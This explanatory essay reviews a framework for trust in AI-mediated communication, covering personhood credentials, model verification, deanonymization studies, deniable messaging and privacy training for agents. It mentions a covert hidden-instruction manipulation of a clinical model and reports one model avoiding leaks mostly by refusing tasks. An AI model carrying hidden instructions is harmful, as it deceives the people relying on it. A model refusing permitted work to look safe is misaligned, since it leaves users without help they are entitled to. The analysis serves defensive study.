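| Enrols at the office | Her identity, and that she has no credential from this office yet | She receives a credential |
| Joins Veritalk | Pseudonym 7F2, held by a real person | Account opens |
| Joins TradeHub | Pseudonym B91, held by a real person | Account opens |
| Tries to open a second Veritalk account | Pseudonym 7F2 again | Veritalk refuses |

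The two services can't connect 7F2 with B91 by comparing their records, though Amina's browser or network address might still reveal that both belong to her. If Veritalk bans her, the ban applies to 7F2, so she can't get around it by signing up again.

Amina could enrol with a second issuer and get another pseudonym. The proposal allows this because a single issuer for everyone would have too much power. If Veritalk accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential, she can have three accounts. Someone who wants 1,000 accounts would need the credentials of at least 334 people. A service could also ask for proof of, say, residence in a legislator's district, so that each constituent counts once.

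### Objections and early use

The most immediate objection is that credentials could exclude people. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures in *Personhood credentials*, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. The paper proposes several kinds of issuer, fallback procedures, and services that require the credential only for extra features. In MIT News' *How to prove humanity online*, co-author Tobin South adds that going to an office in person may be dangerous for some people, which is another reason to have several issuers. But several issuers help only if websites accept the less familiar ones, and a small website may well accept just one or two.

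The promise that credentials will be optional is also doubtful. The 2024 paper predicts that once trustworthy people can prove that they stand behind their AI agents, others will distrust any agent without such proof. It presents this as an advantage because the scheme could work without forcing anyone to take part. But the same reasoning applies to people. If most honest users of a forum display a credential, a dissident who avoids it for good reason will look like a bot. The paper does acknowledge that readers might discount what unverified people write.

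Issuers could abuse their position by creating fake identities or refusing credentials to opponents. The proposed remedies are audits, open-source software, democratic oversight and storing as little personal data as possible. Audits and open-source software could expose fake identities, but they would do little to help a dissident whose government refuses to enrol her.

Holders may also lend or sell their credentials. The proposal relies on expiry dates, repeated checks and limits at each service to counter this. If Veritalk allows one account per credential, someone who sells access gives up their own account, which should discourage regular users but won't discourage people who never wanted one. Unlinkable pseudonyms also make the trade harder to detect, because a buyer can use one rented credential at a hundred services and only a single ordinary account will appear at each.

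Replacing lost credentials creates a similar dilemma. If Amina loses her phone and the office signs a new secret, she gets a new pseudonym at Veritalk. A banned user could get one the same way by pretending to lose a phone. But if the office makes replacement difficult, honest people lose access to services they need.

British Columbia was already issuing a similar credential in 2024. World, the largest system of this general kind, reported six million sign-ups in July of that year. Sam Altman co-founded both OpenAI and Tools for Humanity, the company that led World's early development. *Personhood credentials* discloses this connection and says it endorses no particular system.

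World has since moved into ordinary services. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) reported plans to expand its ID across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. In September 2026, World released open-source tools for building zero-knowledge proofs into phone apps, for uses such as age checks (McConvey, 2026, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*). The following month, it offered banks a product that combines its credentials with checks that a live person is present and checks on AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). Banks generally have to identify their customers anyway, so anonymity matters less there than on a site like Veritalk.

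World's app is now available in more than 150 countries. But users must still visit an Orb to get proof that they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. The number of countries is therefore a poor measure of how many people can get the proof.

Research on what users think of personhood credentials is at an early stage. In 2025 Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people in the United States and Europe about them. Participants suggested credentials that expire, periodic biometric checks and government supervision of issuers. Some of these suggestions fit the 2024 proposal, but government supervision would worry the people who most need protection from their governments.

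### What a badge tells readers

A service that accepts personhood credentials will probably mark verified accounts with a symbol, and Twitter's blue check shows how that can go wrong. The check required proof of identity until November 2022, when Twitter began selling it for $8 a month. Someone bought one for an account impersonating the drug maker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. Eli Lilly lost billions of dollars in market value during the roughly eight hours Twitter took to remove the account. However, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Account Verification on Social Media*, caution that it is hard to say how much of the fall the tweet caused.

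Xiao and colleagues surveyed 299 Americans two months after the change. More than half wrongly believed that the blue check still required proof of identity, and over 80% misunderstood the new gold and grey checks for organizations and governments. Jain and colleagues cite the study as a warning that badges can backfire, though more precisely it shows the danger of changing what a badge means while keeping its appearance. Xiao and colleagues also review two studies from 2019 which found that Twitter's original badge did not make tweets more credible to readers. An inaccurate badge may therefore help impostors even if accurate badges do little good.

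On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the Digital Services Act (DSA), partly because its paid check deceived users and exposed them to impersonation fraud, according to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The DSA does not require platforms to verify anyone, according to *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), by Poland's communications regulator, UKE. By March 2026 X had proposed changes to its verification system for the Commission to assess, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026).

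Readers could misread a personhood badge in similar ways. The badge would show that a person had enrolled and that the account was linked to their credential, but readers might take it to mean that the person uses a real name, tells the truth or writes their own posts.

### Passwords from a shared past

A mother can't use a personhood credential to check whether a caller is her son, because a human scammer could have one too. To confirm who is calling, Jain and colleagues recommend relational passwords, such as the name of the son's third-grade teacher or the place where two friends met in the summer of 2002. These are easy for the right people to remember and hard for most outsiders to guess.

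A family that agrees on a verification phrase and writes it down will find it quickly in an emergency, but so may anyone who gets into the phone where they keep it. An unwritten memory is harder to steal but also harder to retrieve under stress. Some memories are not very private, since a school website may list its teachers and years of stolen messages could answer many questions about a friendship. Colleagues who barely know each other have fewer memories to choose from, so they may need a prearranged code or a call back to a known number.

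In December 2024 the FBI advised people to agree on a secret word or phrase with their families. This favours a password that is easy to remember, which makes sense for a parent who may have only seconds to think. Jain and colleagues suggest asking for the password when something seems suspicious, but most listeners in the voice experiment accepted a clone as the same speaker, so a mother who waits until the voice sounds wrong may never ask. A family rule that every urgent request for money requires the password doesn't depend on her noticing a fake. The person who receives the call should ask for the password, since a swindler could otherwise demand it first and use it on another relative.

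### Checking which model is running

AI models need verification as well. A doctor may want proof that an answer came from the clinical model her hospital approved, and employees would want the same proof for a model of their chief executive. In the simplest method Jain and colleagues describe, the provider attaches a hash of the model's weights to each answer, and the doctor's software compares it with the hash of the approved version. This reveals an accidental change of model without disclosing the weights, but the doctor has to trust the provider, because a dishonest provider could run a cheaper model and attach the approved hash.

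Zero-knowledge proofs of inference remove much of the need for that trust. The provider commits to a set of weights and, with each answer, produces a proof that those weights turned the input into the output. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Jain and colleagues called the technique possible but slow for large models. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM system could prove a full run of a 13-billion-parameter model, small by the standards of leading models, in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. That delay might be acceptable for an occasional audit, but not for a doctor who needs an answer during an appointment.

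Even a perfect proof covers only what the provider has to disclose. Someone linked to a drug company could leave the approved weights unchanged and add a hidden instruction to recommend the company's product. The hash would still match. A proof that the right model ran on "some private data", one of the claims Jain and colleagues list, would also still be valid, because the hidden instruction could be part of that data. The doctor would need a proof that the input contained only her question and an approved set of instructions.

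Statistical tests need no cooperation from the provider. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the provider's service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents such a test. With an average of ten answers per prompt, it detected the typical alteration about 77% of the time. Of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. A difference need not mean fraud, since a provider may have compressed the model to save money. The test also requires a trusted copy, which is easy to get for an open-weight model but not for one whose developer keeps the weights secret.

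## Keeping communication within its intended context

Even when people know whom they are talking to, they still have to worry about where their words will go next. Language models can leak private details and can also infer facts that nobody gave them, such as who wrote an anonymous text.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested this on 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Reviewers stay anonymous so that they can criticize colleagues freely. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 saw one review at a time, with no web access, writing samples or list of candidates, and named the right person for 55% of the reviews. The conference never published these reviews or their authors' names, so the model could not have memorized the answers and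 must have recognized the reviewers from other things they had written.

The model's confidence scores also help show which answers are reliable. On recent public texts, its answers were right 87% of the time when its confidence was 25% or more. Someone trying to find a harsh critic could therefore keep the confident answers and ignore the rest.

ICML reviewers publish a lot, which makes them easy to identify from their writing. Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments overall, 79% in a forum for C++ programmers and 13% in one for anthropology. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, named fewer than 2% of the writers it had said it did not know at all. People who have written little online are safer for now, but those who have written a lot can't undo their exposure, because deleting old posts does not remove them from existing models.

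Web access extends the threat to people whose style the model doesn't recognize. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents summaries of 338 Hacker News users' posts, without names or links. The agents found 226 of the users and named the wrong person 25 times, for $1 to $4 per profile. A skilled investigator would have needed hours for each one. All 338 users had linked their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to hide.

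A company can also use what people confide in it for a new purpose without showing it to outsiders. Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, as it began testing ads in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, she wrote that people had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no ulterior agenda. She objected to building advertising on those confidences, though she did not consider advertising wrong in itself. OpenAI said that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would not sell them users' data. It also promised to label ads, keep them away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics, and let users turn off personalization.

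These safeguards mostly limit what advertisers learn. OpenAI still planned to match ads to the subject of a conversation, so a question about paying for a wedding could bring up an ad for a loan. In contextual integrity terms, the sender and recipient stay the same but the rule governing the flow of information changes, which can be enough to break a norm.

### Messages that convince only their recipient

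Deniable messages address the risk that a recipient will pass on what the sender said. The recipient can be sure who sent the message but can't prove it cryptographically to anyone else. Jain and colleagues recommend designated verifier signatures, which provide this deniability because the recipient could have forged them.

Suppose Alice wants to tell Bob that their company's accounts are wrong. Each has a secret key and a public key.

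1. Alice attaches a proof that whoever made it knows either Alice's secret key or Bob's. She can make this proof because she knows her own key.
2. Bob's phone checks the proof against both public keys and finds it valid.
3. Bob knows he didn't make the proof himself. Unless someone has stolen a key, Alice must have made it.
4. Bob forwards everything to their manager. The manager can also check the proof, but it only shows that Alice or Bob made it. Bob could have invented the message and used his own key.

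With an ordinary signature, the manager would have known that Alice's key signed the message.

Messaging apps usually get a similar effect from a shared key. In a toy version, Alice's secret is 7 and her public number is 5⁷ mod 23 = 17, where "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23. Bob's secret is 3 and his public number is 5³ mod 23 = 10. Each combines their own secret with the other's public number:

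Alice: 10⁷ mod 23 = 14

Bob: 17³ mod 23 = 14

Alice uses the shared key, 14, to compute a short tag for her message, and Bob recomputes the tag to check it. An outsider who sees only the public numbers can't feasibly find the key when the numbers are large enough. But Bob can make a valid tag for any message, so a tag can't prove to his manager that Alice wrote the message.

Jain and colleagues point out that this protection assumes the third party doesn't trust the recipient. A manager who has worked with Bob for twenty years will believe him anyway. Disappearing messages help because they erase themselves after a set time, so Bob has nothing to show unless he photographed the screen.

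Provenance tools can make messages harder to deny. Many mail servers sign outgoing email with DKIM, a system that helps the receiving server reject forgeries. The signature can still be checked after delivery, so anyone who obtains a leaked email may be able to confirm that it is genuine. *Cryptographic Deniability* describes leaks of political emails in which such signatures defeated the senders' denials. Content Credentials could likewise make a leaked recording of a private meeting harder to deny. A sender must therefore decide whether outsiders should be able to check a message. A central bank announcing its interest rate wants them to, while an employee raising a suspicion with a colleague probably doesn't.

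Deniability protects people less in court than one would expect from the mathematics. Leiken and Park (2025), in *On the Credibility of Deniable Communication in Court*, argue that courts have always worked with evidence that someone could have forged. Judges generally admit testimony and letters even though either could be false, and let the jury weigh them.

Suppose Wendy says Dan admitted in a Signal chat to stealing her wallet. She can testify that the transcript shows their conversation, and she risks a perjury charge if she lies. Dan's lawyer can cross-examine her and compare the transcript with the one on Dan's phone. The court won't exclude the transcript just because it could have been forged. *Real-World Deniability in Messaging* covers 140 Swiss cases, and the court didn't consider deniability in any of them. Some cryptographers call deniability ineffective for this reason, but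 Leiken and Park think the courts are doing what they should.

They still consider deniability useful. Without a signature that seems to settle the matter, the jury has to ask whether Wendy is reliable, how she got the transcript and whether other evidence supports it. That makes it easier for Dan to contest a fake. Outside court, deniability brings online chat closer to a walk in the woods, where people can talk without creating a record. But a transcript on a phone is still more convincing than a retelling, because most people know that faking one takes effort. Deniability would protect ordinary users better if forging a chat were as easy as lying about what someone said on a walk.

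### Training models on privacy norms

Contextual training fits a model to the setting in which people will use it. In the paper's example, someone who asks, "Are these symptoms COVID?" might be a patient who needs medical evidence or a screenwriter who wants symptoms that suit a plot. Jain and colleagues expected this training to reduce misrepresentation of groups and of where content came from, but did not list leaks among the problems it addresses. Researchers have since used similar methods against leaks, because AI agents now read people's emails and calendars before writing to others on their behalf.

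For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) built 1,350 scenarios in which an agent has to send a message or take some other action after reading private material. People compared two responses to each scenario, marked whether each response leaked something sensitive or omitted something the task needed, and explained their preference. In all, 599 people supplied 3,516 annotations.

The researchers then trained small models by reinforcement learning. For each scenario, a model wrote four responses, and an AI judge compared them in pairs, guided by the human comments on that scenario. Training made the model more likely to write responses like those the judge preferred. A penalty for very short responses kept the models from avoiding leaks by saying almost nothing.

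On 200 scenarios held back for testing, the results were:

| Model | Leaked | Omitted something needed | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, after training | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |

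Training cut leaks by nearly half in both small models, but about two thirds of their responses still leaked or omitted something. GPT-5.5, a much larger OpenAI model, did better without this training, and a prompt that stressed privacy reduced its leak rate to 14.5%. These rates overstate how often agents leak in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which a model had already leaked. AI models also wrote the scenarios and graded the test.

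The omission column matters because an agent can avoid leaks by leaving out information the task needs. When Tamber and colleagues used a reward model trained on people's preferences and leak labels but not their omission labels, Nemotron's leaks fell slightly further, to 27.8%, but its omissions rose to 62.4%. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tested fifteen agents on everyday requests, also distinguishes withholding private information from refusing the task. GPT-5.4 kept its leakage fairly low mainly by refusing tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused only 1.7% of them and leaked in 13.7%.

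Researchers dispute whether such experiments measure contextual integrity at all. In a 2025 ICML paper, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine earlier attempts to apply the theory to language models. All nine used laws, general directives or people's preferences in place of privacy norms, and none examined whether the norms themselves were legitimate. These substitutes can differ from privacy norms in practice. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate her privacy. Patients may dislike a rule that doctors must report certain diseases, even though it serves public health.

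*PrivacyAlign* came out too late for the review, but the objection applies to it. Tamber and colleagues hold that human judgment helps define privacy violations, while Shvartzshnaider and Duddu treat surveys of people's judgments only as a starting point for finding the norms. The objection is strongest where people disagree. In roughly 22% of comparisons, two annotators disagreed about whether a response leaked information, and a majority vote can't show which of them understood the norm. The objection is weaker in easy cases. Almost any theory would count it as wrong for an agent to mention an employee's miscarriage while rescheduling a meeting, and training on ordinary people's reactions could prevent that. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that such work can be useful if researchers describe it as inspired by contextual integrity.

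### Six other strategies

**Usage policies** restrict who may use a model and for what. A hospital could require a clinician's login for a diagnostic tool so that patients don't misread its answers, but this would also shut out patients who have no doctor to ask.

**Rate limits** make mass communication slower or more expensive. Charging one cent per email would have added only $324 to the cost of the experiment in which researchers sent 32,398 letters to American state legislators. Charging one dollar would deter more lobbyists, but it would also deter constituents with little money.

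**Prompt protection and interface design** work as someone types. Software can block a Social Security number before it reaches the model, or remind users what the company will keep. These reminders help only if they are complete. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial AI agents, found that the memories users could see contained on average 20% less information than the agents had stored.

**Data verification** would let a developer prove which data went into a model. This matters partly because models trained on the output of earlier models lose the rarer details of the original data, a problem called model collapse. A clinic might want proof that a model learned from real patient records rather than records generated by another model. Research on such proofs was at an early stage in 2023. Proof of where the records came from would also not show that the patients had agreed to their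 use.

**Data cooperatives** pool their members' data and bargain over its use. In her essay, Hitzig suggested a trust or cooperative as one way to give users control over what they tell chatbots. Working out what each group's data is worth is difficult. Suppose nurses' notes improve a model by 10 points on their own but by only 2 points if the model already has doctors' notes. The Shapley value averages these gains over the possible orders of adding the data, which credits the nurses with 6 points. An exact calculation for 20 groups would require the model's performance on 2²⁰ combinations of data, or more than a million.

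**Secure data sharing** lets organizations compute something together without showing one another their records. Suppose three hospitals want their total number of cases of a rare disease. A hospital with 12 cases splits that number into three random parts, such as 40, −35 and 7. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the other hospitals, which do the same. Each hospital adds up the parts it holds, and the three sums together equal the total. However, two hospitals working together could still subtract their figures from the total to find the third's.

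### Does the chief executive need the framework?

Jain and colleagues' advice on the chief executive's mimetic model combines four of their strategies. Suppose an employee asks the model whether the company will close her team. If a privacy review had removed the restructuring plans from its training, it could only guess, and if the executive had to check the answer, she might as well give it herself. Contextual confidence lets the model answer but makes sure the employee knows what she is dealing with. Each of the four recommendations, though, could also come from somewhere else:

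| Recommendation | What it guards against | Who else might suggest it |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension tests for employees | Taking the model's guess for a decision | A manager planning staff training |
| Regular proof that the model is genuine | An impostor model | A security team |
| Disclosure in every outgoing message | Taking the model for the executive | A lawyer applying AI disclosure rules |
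| Deniable messages for off-the-record talk | Reuse of frank remarks | A privacy reviewer concerned with confidentiality |

The framework is therefore useful mainly as a checklist, since few reviewers would think of all four. Deniable messages are also a poor fit for this case, because they would mostly protect the executive. If the employee criticizes her boss to the model, the human resources department won't need cryptographic proof, because it trusts the company's own system. If the model promises her a new post, she would want to be able to prove that it did.

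The list also omits a rule about what the model may do with what employees tell it. Jain and colleagues notice that this is unclear, and that the executive wants the model to gather information for her, but none of their four recommendations resolves this. A company applying contextual integrity would ask directly who receives the employees' words and on what terms. It could then decide, for example, that the model may report how many people are worried about closures but not who they are.

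### Commitment and accountability

Such a rule helps only if people follow it. Jain and colleagues say that their strategies mainly set norms, and they divide enforcement into commitment and accountability. Commitment means making sure that everyone knows the rule and knows that everyone else knows it. A video service might announce that it is recording and ask participants to agree to terms for using the recording. Accountability means penalizing people who break the rule. A participant who publishes the recording might be sued for breach of contract.

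Existing tools are weak on both counts. Many people accept terms they haven't read, so they may not know what they agreed to. Some messaging apps notify users of screenshots, but they can't detect a second phone photographing the screen. Platforms let users report fake accounts, but reports often have little effect.

OpenAI's promises about advertising are commitments in this sense. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow them, but feared ad revenue would give the company a strong reason to override its own rules later. She proposed independent oversight with binding power over the use of conversation data, which would add accountability.

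Anonymous reviewers have less protection. A conference can forbid authors to identify their reviewers and reject the papers of anyone it catches. But an author can paste a review into a language model to try to work out who wrote it, and the conference will probably never find out.
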